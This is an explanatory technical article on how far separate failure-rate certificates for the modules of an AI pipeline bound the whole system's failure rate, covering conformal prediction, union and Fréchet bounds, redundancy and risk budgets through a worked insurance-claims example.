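# Certifying modular AI systems without joint access to their modules' outputs: distribution-free guarantees and what they cost

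## What does it mean to certify a system from its modules?

A modular AI system passes an input through several components, or modules, each of which produces its own output and can be wrong in its own way. In retrieval-augmented generation, one model looks up passages and another uses them to write an answer. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) also lists text-processing chains that find names in a sentence, link each name to a database entry and assign it a type, and software agents built from a planner, a tool and a critic. Different developers often train and test the modules separately. A developer who has tested a module can issue a certificate for it, which gives an upper bound on the probability that the module fails, together with the confidence and the conditions under which the bound holds. Someone who assembles a system from certified modules does not yet have such a bound for the system as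 a whole.

An insurer might handle claim letters with three modules. A retriever finds the policy clause that applies, an extractor reads the amount of the loss from the letter, and a decision module pays or refuses the claim. Each module is certified to have a failure rate of at most 5%. On what share of letters does something go wrong?

Suppose each of the three modules fails on exactly 5% of letters, the most its certificate allows. The share of letters with at least one failure is 5% if all three modules fail on the same letters and 15% if no two fail on the same letter. It can't exceed 15%, because the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound). Independent failures would give 14.3%, but the insurer can't tell from the certificates whether the failures are independent.

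### How a module gets its certificate

A common way to make such a certificate is split conformal prediction, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains for practitioners. The module returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single guess, and the method makes the set large enough to contain the true answer with a chosen probability, called the coverage. The module fails when the true answer is missing from the set. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for any model and any data distribution, provided that new cases are drawn in the same way as the old ones.

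The developer of the extractor would go about it as follows.

1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a candidate answer fits the model's output badly. One minus the probability that the model gives to the candidate is a usual choice.
2. Take n labelled letters that played no part in training, the calibration set, and compute the score of the true answer on each.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one at rank ceil((1 − α)(n + 1)) as the threshold, where α is the tolerable failure rate and ceil means rounding up.
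4. On a new letter, return every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the sorted scores for ten letters are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09, 0.13, 0.18, 0.27, 0.35, 0.62 and 0.88, and α is 20%. The rank is ceil(0.8 × 11) = 9, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.62. For a new letter in smudged handwriting, the model gives probability 0.51 to a loss of £4,200, 0.40 to £2,400 and 0.09 to £420. The scores for these amounts are 0.49, 0.60 and 0.91. The extractor returns the first two amounts because their scores are below the threshold.

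At α = 5%, the same ten letters are too few. The rank becomes ceil(0.95 × 11) = 11, but there are only ten scores, so the method sets the threshold to infinity. The extractor then returns every possible amount, which always includes the correct one but is useless. A finite threshold at 5% requires at least 19 letters.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration letters and the new letter among themselves would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that independence is more than the method needs. Under exchangeability the new letter's score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions among the sorted scores (leaving ties aside). In the example there are eleven positions, and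 nine of them put the new score at or below the ninth calibration score, so the set contains the true amount with probability 9/11, or 81.8%. In general

1 − α ≤ P(true answer in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

This argument assumes nothing about the model. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or the score is badly chosen, but the prediction sets will be large. This is why Angelopoulos and Bates treat the choice of score as the main engineering decision.

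The probability is also an average over all inputs, so a module can meet its certificate while failing on every input of one kind. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups of people, 90% and 10% of the population, where the sets always cover the first group and never the second; coverage is then 90%, as promised. Likewise, an extractor that reads every typed letter correctly and no handwritten one meets a 5% certificate if 5% of letters are handwritten. If the retriever and the decision module fail on exactly those letters too, the pipeline fails on 5% of letters. With the same three certificates, it fails on 15% if each module fails on a different 5%.

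### An average over calibrations, or the system in use

The probability in the conformal guarantee also averages over the draw of the calibration set. Two developers who follow the four steps with different letters get different thresholds, and the insurer runs only one of the two resulting extractors, which may be the worse one.

Once the calibration set is drawn, coverage is a fixed number, but that number varies from draw to draw. It follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down, a result Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vladimir Vovk. For the extractor calibrated on ten letters, this is Beta(9, 2). Its mean is the 81.8% found above, but the extractor has about a 38% chance of covering less than 80% of letters and about a 15% chance of covering less than 70%. More data narrows the spread. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%,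 coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly that many cases. The distribution still centres close to the target, so at α = 5% and n = 1,000, almost half of calibration draws produce an extractor that fails on more than 5% of letters, though only slightly more.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) applies this distinction to whole chains of modules. The marginal risk of a chain is its failure probability averaged over the possible outcomes of training and calibration, while the realized-chain risk is the failure probability of the one chain in operation. Li shows that adding up averaged certificates bounds only the marginal risk. If the insurer's three certificates are averaged in this way, the 15% bound applies only to the average, and the pipeline that handles the claims may fail more often.

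One way to get a guarantee for the module in use is to calibrate more strictly. Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) defines a two-parameter guarantee under which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data drawn, the resulting module fails with probability at most ε. Its simple method needs well over −ln δ / (2ε²) cases, which is about 600 when both parameters are 5%. Zwart's *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) instead inverts the exact Beta distribution of the failure rate to find the least strict rank that satisfies the chosen ε and δ. With 1,000 calibration letters, a failure rate of at most 5% on average requires the score at rank 951. Guaranteeing that rate with 95% confidence for the extractor in use requires rank 962.

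The other way is to fix the threshold and then test the module on fresh labelled letters, a design that Zwart calls calibrate-and-audit. Each fresh letter is then an independent trial with the same unknown failure probability, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The test cannot reuse the calibration letters, because they determined the threshold.

From k failures in n trials, the Clopper-Pearson bound gives an upper limit U on the failure probability by solving

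P(Binomial(n, U) ≤ k) = δ.

In words, U is the failure rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would turn up with probability only δ. Any higher rate would make the result rarer still. The bound is exact in the sense that it uses the binomial distribution itself and no normal approximation, so it stays valid for small samples and for rare failures. When there are no failures at all, U equals 1 − δ^(1/n), or about 3/n at 95% confidence, and 59 letters without a failure are enough to certify 5%. On 1,000 letters the extractor may fail up to 38 times, an observed rate of 3.8%, and still earn a 5% certificate at 95% confidence. (The stricter rank of 962 leaves exactly 38 calibration scores above the threshold. Both numbers come out of the same binomial sum.)

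An audit can also certify rates that the Beta law does not cover, and this use matters more for systems. The Beta law covers only how often a single module's true answer falls inside its set. Zwart finds no comparable law for other rates, such as how often a system defers to a person or errs when it commits to an answer, and certifies those from an independent audit set. Another such rate is how often at least one of three separately calibrated modules fails. The Clopper-Pearson bound applies to it directly, provided that somebody can count the letters on which at least one module failed.

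### What counts as a failure of the system

The insurer's pipeline is a series system, which fails if any module fails, whereas a redundant system fails only if all its modules fail. Suppose the insurer buys a second extractor from another developer, runs both on every letter and sends the letter to a clerk when they disagree. A wrong amount gets past this check only if both extractors get it wrong.

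When modules tend to fail on the same inputs, a series system fails less often than it would if failures were independent, and a redundant system fails more often. Li works this out for two modules that each fail on 5% of inputs. If the failures are independent, at least one module fails on 9.75% of inputs and both fail on 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.298 between the failures, the average that Li measured in an intrusion-detection pipeline, at least one fails on 8.33% and both fail on 1.67%. The correlation therefore makes the series system about 15% less likely to fail and the redundant system 6.7 times as likely to fail. Li did not run a redundant system, so the second figure is calculated from the measured correlation. When failures tend to coincide, an insurer who assumes independence overestimates the risk of the pipeline and underestimates the risk of the paired extractors.

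"The system failed" can also mean that the final answer was wrong, regardless of whether any module failed. The two meanings differ when a module fails but the result is still right, as when the retriever misses the relevant clause and the decision module refuses a claim that should be refused anyway. Testing only the final answer is simpler. *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* (Gong, Yao et al., 2023) describes this approach as its baseline, which treats the whole system as a black box, collects inputs with the correct final result, and runs split conformal prediction on the end-to-end error. For calibration data, the insurer needs only letters labelled with the right decision, not the modules' intermediate outputs or labels for them.

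A guarantee that every module was right requires more labelling than a guarantee about the final output alone. For each test letter, somebody has to establish which clause applied and what the loss was, then compare both with what the modules returned. This is why Kotte's set-up has a true target for every stage. The extra labelling is worthwhile when people rely on the intermediate outputs, as they do if the refusal letter quotes the clause or a claims handler later works from the extracted amount. With either guarantee, the labels exist only in a test. Li stresses that coverage failures cannot be monitored in operation, since checking them requires the true answers, and that the rate at which a system escalates cases to a person is a different quantity, which may not rise and fall with the failure rate.

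### How much the assembler can see

Between holding three certificates and having the run of all three modules there are several intermediate positions, and what the insurer can prove depends on which one it occupies. In order of increasing access:

| What the assembler holds | In the claims pipeline | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates only | Three figures of 5% | A bound computed from the figures |
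| Each module's own test records | Three pass/fail logs, on three unrelated sets of letters | Each module's observed failure rate, and a bound at any confidence |
| Counts of shared failures for pairs | The number of letters on which the retriever and the extractor both failed, and the same for the other two pairs | The overlap of each pair, that is, the probability that both fail on the same input |
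| Pass/fail records of all modules on the same inputs | One log with a column for each module | A direct count of the letters on which the system failed |
| Raw scores of all modules on the same inputs | The same log with nonconformity scores in it | New thresholds, chosen for the system as a whole |

Access is joint once records from several modules refer to the same inputs. Own-record logs, however long, don't show whether the retriever and the extractor fail on the same letters. Pairwise counts show how often two modules fail together, but the insurer's system has three, and the pairwise counts don't determine how often all three fail together.

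The last two rows differ in what the assembler can do about a bad result. The insurer can measure the pipeline as it stands with pass/fail records, but with raw scores it can recalibrate the modules together. Kotte's method does this, and it requires every module's score on one common labelled set.

An assembler may be stuck near the top of the table for several reasons. According to Li, modules come from different vendors or on different release cycles, their scores may not be comparable, and often only a log of passes and failures was kept. Gong and colleagues name limited resources, security and privacy as obstacles to collecting data on the whole system. An insurer could face all of these problems at once. The retriever's developer may have tested it on another company's letters, which the developer is not allowed to share, and the decision module may be a paid service that returns an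 answer without a score. Li accepts that joint recalibration is better wherever it is possible, and offers separate certification for the cases where it is not.

### The price of certifying the modules apart

The loss in tightness from lacking joint access is the difference between the tightest valid upper bound on the system's failure probability without joint data and the tightest valid bound with it. Both bounds must concern the same failure event and hold at the same confidence, or the difference will also reflect the mismatch between them. Confidence is easy to get wrong. If each of the insurer's three certificates holds with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is mistaken may be as high as 15%. For all three to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs 98.3%, and a developer who tests on 1,000 letters can then record at most 35 failures and still pass, down from 38.

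Suppose each module recorded 35 failures on its own separate sample of 1,000 letters. The insurer can claim from the certificates alone that the pipeline fails on at most 15% of letters. Now suppose it obtains joint access, runs all three modules on the same 1,000 fresh letters, and finds 70 on which at least one module failed. The Clopper-Pearson bound on that single count is 8.5%, again at 95% confidence, so the bound without joint access is 6.5 percentage points higher.

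The figures are invented, but they show that the 6.5-point difference between the two bounds has two sources. One is sampling slack, the looseness that comes from finite test data and shrinks as the data grows. If the observed rates are the true ones, unlimited separate testing of each module would lower the insurer's bound from 15% to 10.5% (three times 3.5%), and unlimited joint testing would lower the other bound from 8.5% to 7%. The difference would then be 3.5 points, so sampling slack accounts for 3.0 of the original 6.5. The remaining 3.5 points come from the identification gap, the uncertainty that remains even with unlimited data of the kind available. Someone who knows that each module fails on exactly 3.5% of letters, but knows nothing about how the failures coincide, can only say that the pipeline's failure rate is between 3.5% and 10.5%. The three developers could not remove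 these 3.5 points by testing more letters separately.

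## What can separate certificates guarantee on their own?

With three certificates of 5% and no joint data, the insurer can promise that the pipeline fails on at most 15% of letters. No calculation from the same three figures can lower that number, because all three modules could meet their certificates while the pipeline fails on exactly 15% of letters. A similar argument shows what certificates can guarantee for a redundant system, where the lack of joint data weakens the guarantee far more. Both arguments depend on each module still meeting its certificate inside the system.

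### The bounds and the cases that reach them

Write p₁, …, pₘ for the failure probabilities of m modules. The union bound follows from counting failures letter by letter. A letter on which j modules fail adds j to the number of module failures. It adds 1 to the number of pipeline failures if j is at least 1, and nothing otherwise. No letter adds more to the second count than to the first, so averaging over letters gives

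P(at least one module fails) ≤ p₁ + … + pₘ.

The pipeline also fails whenever its worst module does, so its failure rate is at least the largest pₖ.

In a redundant system, all the modules can fail only on letters where the best one fails, so the failure rate is at most the smallest pₖ. A lower limit comes from applying the union bound to successes. The chance that at least one module succeeds is at most the sum of the success rates, which is m − (p₁ + … + pₘ). Together these are the Fréchet bounds:

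max pₖ ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, Σpₖ)

max(0, Σpₖ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min pₖ

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper on certifying chains of AI agents, constructs joint distributions that reach the limits. The construction amounts to placing each letter at a random point on a circle with a circumference of 1. Module k has an arc of length pₖ and fails on the letters that land in it, so its failure rate is pₖ wherever the arc lies.

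Arcs laid end to end do not overlap until they cover the circle, so the pipeline's failure rate is their total length, up to a maximum of 1, where it fails on every letter. If all the arcs start at the same point, the shorter ones lie inside the longer ones, so at least one module fails along the longest arc and all of them fail along the shortest. Laying success arcs of length 1 − pₖ end to end gives the lower limit on a redundant system's failure rate.

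For three modules that each fail on 5% of letters:

| How the failures fall | At least one fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| On separate letters | 15% | 0% |
| Independently | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| On the same letters | 5% | 5% |

All three rows are consistent with the same certificates, so a rule that uses only the certificates gives the same bound for every row, and that bound must be valid in all three. The bound can't be lower than 15% for the pipeline, or 5% for a redundant system built from the same modules.

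In 1854 George Boole posed the general problem of finding the limits on the probability of a combination of events, given the probabilities of some events. Maurice Fréchet derived the inequalities explicitly in 1935. A year later Carlo Emilio Bonferroni published a family of inequalities that account for overlaps between pairs, triples and larger groups of events. The union bound is the simplest member of that family, so many papers call it the Bonferroni bound. Dividing an error budget equally among several tests is also named after him, although he did not invent it. Later authors recast Boole's problem as a linear program, which assigns a probability to each of the 2ᵐ patterns of success and failure and searches for the worst assignment that fits the known probabilities.

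### What the missing data costs a chain

In the sum p₁ + … + pₘ, a letter on which j modules fail counts j times, but the pipeline fails on it only once. The union bound therefore exceeds the pipeline's true failure rate by the average number of surplus failures per letter, meaning failures after the first. Surplus failures are few when failures are rare and independent. Three independent modules that each fail on 5% of letters produce an average of 0.74 surplus failures per 100 letters, so the bound is 15% and the true rate is 14.3%.

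The bound is far above the true failure rate only when failures overlap heavily. Suppose all three modules fail on a share s of the letters, perhaps because the scans are badly blurred, and each module fails alone on a further 5% − s. The pipeline then fails on 15% − 2s of letters. The true rate is half the bound when s is 3.75%, which means that three-quarters of each module's failures are on letters where the other two also fail. In one experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, two agents running the same model overlapped even more, both failing on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Even with complete overlap, the bound is at most m times the true rate, because the true rate is never below the largest pₖ.

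In long chains, the guarantee can also fall to zero. The guaranteed success rate is 1 − Σpₖ, which reaches zero when the failure rates add up to 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that this happens whenever the m modules' mean success rate is 1 − 1/m or lower, and they call such a guarantee "right and useless". Four modules that each succeed on 75% of inputs have a guaranteed joint success rate of zero. If their failures were independent, their joint success rate would be 31.6%. In the worst case, each module fails on a different quarter of the inputs, so every input causes one module to fail.

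Modules as reliable as the insurer's can also reach this point if there are enough of them:

| Modules, each failing on 5% | Guaranteed success without joint data | Success if independent | Success if failures coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 85.7% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 35.8% | 95% |

To guarantee 90% over twenty modules, each one has to succeed on 99.5% of inputs.

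### Why redundancy earns almost no credit

Suppose the insurer screens claims for fraud with two monitors from different developers, each of which misses at most 1% of fraudulent claims. A fraudulent claim gets through only if both monitors miss it. If their misses were independent, at most 0.01% of fraudulent claims would get through. Without joint data, the insurer can guarantee only that at most 1% will, which is 100 times as much. The second monitor doesn't improve the guarantee, and adding more monitors with the same 1% limit wouldn't either, because they might all miss the same claims.

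The factor is 100 here, but was barely above 1 for the chain, because the second module matters on a much smaller share of cases. In the chain, it matters on the 95% of letters that the first module handles correctly. If it fails on 5% of all letters, it can fail on at most 5/95 of those, or 5.3%. In a redundant system, the second monitor matters only on the 1% of fraudulent claims that the first one misses. Its miss rate of 1% over all fraudulent claims is compatible with any miss rate from 0 to 100% on that group. If it misses 30% of them, the pair lets through 0.3% of fraudulent claims, thirty times the 0.01% it would let through if the misses were independent.

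Voting systems fall between the two. Suppose three extractors read every amount, and the vote can go wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. If each extractor is wrong on 5% of letters and their errors are independent, this happens on about 0.7% of letters. Without joint data, the best guarantee is 7.5%, because there are up to 15 extractor failures per 100 letters and each bad vote requires at least two. The error rate could reach 7.5% if each of the three possible pairs failed together on a different 2.5% of letters. The insurer would therefore get a stronger guarantee, 5%, by using a single extractor.

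*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed and so far unvalidated procedure for authorising AI deployments, requires assessors to use the Fréchet limits for two safeguards unless somebody has demonstrated independence. If the safeguards fail with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, these limits put the chance that both fail between 0 and 0.1.

Joint testing can certify a lower joint failure rate than separate certificates can, but lower rates take more data. Srivastava calculates that, at 95% confidence, 299 trials without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 1%, and 2,995 certify 0.1%. The insurer could therefore lower the guaranteed rate at which both monitors miss a fraudulent claim from 1% to 0.1% by running them on 2,995 known fraudulent claims and finding none that both missed. To certify the 0.01% that independence would imply, it would need about 30,000 such claims.

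### When multiplying success rates is legitimate

For a chain, it is tempting to multiply: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 is 85.7%, slightly better than 85%. Independence would justify this, but a weaker condition is enough. By the chain rule of probability,

P(all succeed) = P(1 succeeds) × P(2 succeeds | 1 succeeded) × P(3 succeeds | 1 and 2 succeeded).

Li uses this identity to show that the product is a valid bound if each module's guarantee holds on the inputs that all the earlier modules handled correctly. A module's behavior after an earlier failure doesn't matter, because the pipeline has already failed.

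Ordinary certificates don't meet this condition, because they average over all inputs. Long letters may quote the policy clause in full, which helps the retriever, and mention a dozen amounts, which makes extraction harder. The letters that the retriever handles correctly would then be harder than average for the extractor. The extractor's failure rate on them can be as high as 5/95, or 5.26%, and the decision module's failure rate on the letters that both modules handle correctly can be as high as 5/90, or 5.56%. Multiplying the corresponding success rates gives 0.95 × 0.9474 × 0.9444 ≈ 85%, the same guarantee as the union bound.

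To get the extra 0.7 points, a developer would have to run the retriever on labelled letters, keep those on which it succeeded, and certify the extractor on them. The decision module would then need a certificate for the letters that both earlier modules got right. These steps require access to the upstream modules or their records, so the certificates would no longer be separate. Li does not check the condition in the paper's experiments.

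An earlier version of the framework in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* multiplied the success rates of agents and of the handoffs between them, under an independence condition that nobody had tested. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that, for a chain of two modules, the product is off by exactly the covariance between the two successes. The error for a redundant pair has the same size. When failures tend to coincide, a chain is safer than independence suggests, while a redundant pair is riskier. The paper's main warning, that assuming independence gives operators false comfort, therefore applies to redundant designs.

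### Dividing a risk budget

An insurer can also start from a target for the whole pipeline, such as failing on at most 10% of claims. By the union bound, a pipeline of three modules meets this target if each module fails on at most 3.33% of claims. This stricter limit makes each module's output less precise.

Suppose each module estimates a sum of money and its errors follow a normal distribution. An interval that extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the estimate misses the true value 10% of the time. To miss only 3.33% of the time, it has to extend 2.128 standard deviations, which makes it 29% wider. If the insurer knew that the errors were independent, it could let each module miss 3.45% of the time, because three success rates of 96.55% multiply to 90% (the Šidák correction). Each interval would then extend 2.114 standard deviations, so not knowing how the errors relate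 adds 0.014 standard deviations on either side. Extending each interval 1.645 standard deviations would be enough only if all three always missed on the same claims.

The widening is modest because large errors are very rare under a normal distribution. Splitting the 10% among ten modules gives half-widths of 2.576, and splitting it among a hundred gives 3.291. Intervals widen more when errors have heavier tails. For the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often, the three-way split makes each interval about three times as wide.

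For a classifier, the guarantee requires larger prediction sets. Li argues that a security agent with sets this large would have to refer far more cases to human analysts, though the experiments don't measure how many.

A split budget also requires more calibration data. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, states the conformal rank rule for scores without ties: if the threshold leaves r of the n calibration scores above it, the module's average failure rate is (r + 1)/(n + 1). With r = 0, the strictest finite threshold, a 10% failure rate requires 9 calibration examples and a 3.33% rate requires 29. With r = 4, the numbers are 49 and 149. Splitting the budget three ways therefore roughly triples the calibration set each module needs.

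Under the union bound, the guarantee depends only on the total, so the insurer can divide the 10% among the modules in any way. Li proves that equal shares give the best bound under the stronger condition that permits multiplication, but the advantage is slight. Three shares of 3.33% give a failure rate of at most 9.67%, compared with at most 9.83% for shares of 8%, 1% and 1%. The insurer can therefore give the largest share to the module whose output would suffer most from a strict limit.

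### Adding up the confidence failures

Certificates that come with a confidence level have a second quantity to combine. Suppose module k has a failure rate of at most εₖ, and that this holds with confidence 1 − δₖ over the draw of its calibration or test data. Calafiore states the rule for combining such certificates:

failure rate of the system ≤ ε₁ + … + εₘ, with confidence at least 1 − (δ₁ + … + δₘ).

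The proof uses the union bound twice, once for the chance that any certificate is wrong and once for the chance that any module fails on a new input. Neither step requires the modules or their data sets to be independent. So if three certificates each bound a module's failure rate at 5% with 95% confidence, the chance that any of the three modules fails is at most 15%, with 85% confidence.

Both sums increase the number of test letters needed. To certify the whole pipeline at 5% with 95% confidence, the insurer needs each module certified at 1.67% with 98.3% confidence. Each module must then process 244 letters without a failure, which takes 732 letters if the modules use separate ones. A joint test gives the same certificate with 59 letters on which no module fails.

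Calafiore tested the rule on a simulated physical system, using a simple model to predict its output four steps ahead. Each prediction step is treated as a module and has its own error margin, set from 120 calibration examples. Calafiore divided a 22% risk budget among the four steps in three ways: 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%; 5.5% each; and 7%, 6%, 5% and 4%. The combined certificate is 22% in each case, with a confidence between 91% and 93%.

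How the risk was divided among the steps made a large difference to what the system could do. A controller had to pick the largest constant input that kept the predicted output, plus the error margin, below a limit. When the later steps had larger shares of the risk, their margins were narrower. The controller then chose an average input of 0.349, and the true output exceeded the limit with an average probability of 1.7%. With the shares reversed, the average input fell to 0.237 and the probability to 0.25%. The certificate is the same for both divisions, but a user would prefer the first for performance and the second for staying below the limit.

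In the simulation, the true probability of a miss at one or more steps averaged about 6.2%, far below the certified 22%. Most of this gap has little to do with dependence. In each version, the four thresholds had six calibration scores above them in total, so by the formula (r + 1)/(n + 1) the steps' average risks add up to 10/121, or 8.3%. The 2 points between 8.3% and 6.2% come from misses at different steps that overlap. The other 14 points come from requiring high confidence at every step with only 120 calibration examples, and a larger calibration set would reduce them. Knowing that the errors were independent would have helped little, since multiplying the success rates lowers the certified 22% only to 20.3%.

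### Errors that add up

Sometimes the size of an error matters more than whether a module failed. Suppose one module estimates the damage to a building, another estimates the damage to its contents, and the insurer pays the total. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of £100. If the errors are independent, the insurer will overpay by more than £233 on 5% of claims. That threshold rises to £329 if the two errors are always equal, and to £392 under the worst possible dependence between them.

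The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov posed the general problem of bounding the distribution of a sum when only the distributions of its two parts are known. G. D. Makarov and Ludger Rüschendorf solved it independently in the early 1980s, as Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, recount. Let F and G be the distribution functions of the errors X and Y, so that F(x) is the probability that X is at most x. For every way of splitting a threshold z into x + y,

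P(X + Y ≤ z) ≥ F(x) + G(y) − 1.

This again follows from the union bound. For any split z = x + y, the total can exceed z only if X exceeds x or Y exceeds y, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the two separate chances. The split that makes the right-hand side largest gives the best bound.

For two normal errors with equal spread, the best split is even. Schneider (2011), in *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function*, derives a closed form for the bound. For standard normal errors and a positive threshold z, it is 2Φ(z/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting this to 0.95 gives Φ(z/2) = 0.975, so z/2 is 1.96 and z is 3.92. In effect, the insurer allows each estimate half of its 5%. It could do this with certificates alone, because if each estimate is too high by more than £196 on at most 2.5% of claims, the total is too high by more than £392 on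 at most 5%.

When the spreads differ, the best split of the risk is uneven. Schneider finds it at the point where the two error densities are equal, so that moving a pound of allowance from one error to the other no longer reduces the combined risk. If the contents error has a standard deviation of £200 instead of £100, the best split assigns a risk of about 3.5% to the contents and 1.5% to the building. The bound on the total is then £579, compared with £588 for equal shares.

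Other forms of dependence can be worse for the insurer than perfect correlation, even though perfect correlation gives the total its largest possible variance. This is because the insurer is asking about a single point of the distribution, the smallest total among the worst 5% of claims. Under perfect correlation, a claim at the 95th percentile of one error is also at the 95th percentile of the other, and its total is £329. Claims further out have much larger totals, such as £465 where both errors are at the 99th percentile, and these are higher than they need to be to raise the 95% point.

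The worst arrangement pairs the top 5% of building errors with the top 5% of contents errors in reverse order, so that the largest of one goes with the smallest of the other. For example, a building error at the 96th percentile (£175) is paired with a contents error at the 99th (£233), for a total of £408. The smallest total among these pairs is £392, from two errors at the 97.5th percentile. Under perfect correlation, the largest totals would be higher, but the smallest would be only £329.

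The worst-case arrangement depends on the threshold. The arrangement that maximises the 95% point gives a 99% point of only £427, below the £465 under perfect correlation. An arrangement that reverses only the top 1% raises the 99% point to £515. Zhang and Richardson distinguish two properties that earlier papers tended to conflate. The first is that a bound is the best possible at each threshold, and the second is that a single joint distribution reaches it at every threshold. A bound can have the first property without the second. They prove that the Makarov bound always has the first. At some thresholds no joint distribution reaches it exactly, though some come arbitrarily close.

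The bounds for failures are special cases of the bound for sums. Let X and Y equal 1 when their respective modules fail and 0 when they succeed, with failure rates of 50% and 40%, as in one of Zhang and Richardson's examples. If X + Y is below 1, neither module failed. The probability of this is at least 10%, which matches the union bound of 90% on at least one failure. If X + Y is at most 1, the modules did not both fail. The probability of this is at least 60%, which matches the Fréchet limit of 40% on joint failure.

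With three or more errors, dividing the budget still gives a valid bound on the total, but a tighter one may exist. For three standard normal errors, giving each a 1.67% share yields a bound of 3 × 2.128, or 6.38. But each error averages at most 2.06 over any 5% of claims, so the total averages at most 6.19 over the worst 5% and can't exceed 6.19 on all of them.

Financial risk managers call the worst-case quantile of a sum the worst value at risk. All these calculations take the distribution of each separate error as given, but the assumed distributions may be wrong. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) extends Makarov's bounds to errors whose true distributions lie within a stated distance of the assumed ones.

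## Does a module's certificate still hold inside the system?

The union bound adds up failure rates that developers measured under their own test conditions. The developer of the insurer's decision module tested it on reference inputs (the correct policy clause and amount for each letter), but in the pipeline it receives whatever the retriever and the extractor return. Ignoring overlap between failures leaves the bound loose but valid, whereas relying on a certificate that no longer applies can understate the risk by any amount.

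Gong and colleagues point to two separate problems. The downstream module's inputs no longer follow the distribution it was tested on, and the correct answer changes. Suppose the policy doesn't cover losses of £500 or less, and the extractor reads £4,200 in the letter as £420. A decision module that refuses the claim makes the correct decision for a £420 loss, but the wrong one for the loss stated in the letter.

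Standard corrections for changed inputs deal only with the first problem. In one experiment, Gong and colleagues calibrated only the second of two modules, aiming for 90% coverage, and weighted the calibration cases to resemble the inputs the module received in use. The module's intervals contained the system's correct output 27.5% of the time.

### When upstream success means an exact match

The union bound still holds if any upstream output that differs from the reference counts as a failure. The decision module counts as failing on a letter if it would decide wrongly given the reference input (the correct clause and amount), even if it actually receives something else. When the retriever and the extractor both succeed, the decision module receives the reference input, so the pipeline's decision is wrong only if the decision module fails in this sense. Every wrong decision therefore involves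 a failure of at least one of the three modules. The developers measured these three failure rates, so if each is certified to be at most 5%, the pipeline decides wrongly on at most 15% of letters.

This argument does not depend on how the decision module handles wrong inputs. If the module fails on all of them, its own failure rate in operation could reach 15%, three times its certified limit. The bound for the pipeline still holds, because the extra failures occur on letters where the retriever or the extractor had already failed.

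The match has to be exact in everything the downstream module reads. If the developer tested that module on "£4,200" and the extractor writes "4200.00 GBP", the module may behave differently even though the amount is correct. Exact matches are realistic when the upstream module picks from a fixed list, such as the clauses of a policy, but not when it writes a summary, because a correct summary can be worded in many ways.

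Conformal certificates don't usually guarantee an exact match either. For the smudged letter in the first section, the extractor returned both £4,200 and £2,400, which counts as a success under its certificate if either amount is correct. If the insurer forwards only the more likely amount, the certificate doesn't guarantee how often that amount is right.

### When close enough is not enough

Now suppose the extractor's developer counts a reading as correct if it is within £50 of the true loss. A local glazier charges £510 to replace a window, and 30% of letters claim for this repair. The extractor reads every amount £20 too low, which is within the tolerance, so its failure rate is zero. The decision module always decides correctly when given the true amount, so its failure rate is also zero.

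The pipeline reads £490 for every window, finds it below the £500 limit, and refuses the claim. It fails on 30% of letters, although the two certified failure rates add up to 0%. If every letter were about a window, it would fail on all of them.

One remedy is assume-guarantee reasoning, which software engineers use to check components separately. Each component's output is guaranteed to meet a stated condition, assuming its input meets another, and the components fit together if each guarantee implies the next component's assumption. Here the extractor's reading is guaranteed to be within £50 of the true amount, so the decision module must work for any such reading. Its developer counts a test letter as a failure if any amount in that range leads to a wrong decision. The argument for exact matches then applies again. The decision module fails this stricter test on every window claim, so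 the failure rate bound in its certificate can't be below 30%.

The difficulty is finding the worst input within the tolerance. If a rule compares an amount with a limit, testing the two ends of the range is enough. But when a language model reads summaries, nobody can list every summary within the tolerance, and a sample may miss the worst one.

Priami (2026), in *GenOS*, develops certificates of this kind for AI systems that write code, where one layer turns a prompt into a specification, another writes a program and a third checks it. At each interface, the assembler declares which inputs count as equivalent. A layer's defect is the most that the probability of any outcome can differ between two equivalent inputs. If someone replaces a prompt or a module, and this changes the probabilities at the start of the chain by at most ε₀, the probability of any final outcome changes by at most

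ε₀ + η₁ + … + ηₙ,

where ηₖ is the defect of layer k. Outcomes that the assembler has declared equivalent must count as the same outcome.

This formula bounds a change in behaviour, so the insurer has to add it to a failure rate measured on reference inputs. Suppose the extractor's reading is equivalent to the true amount on all but 5% of letters. Suppose also that the decision module has a defect of 2% and fails on 5% of reference inputs. Together the two modules then fail on at most 12% of letters.

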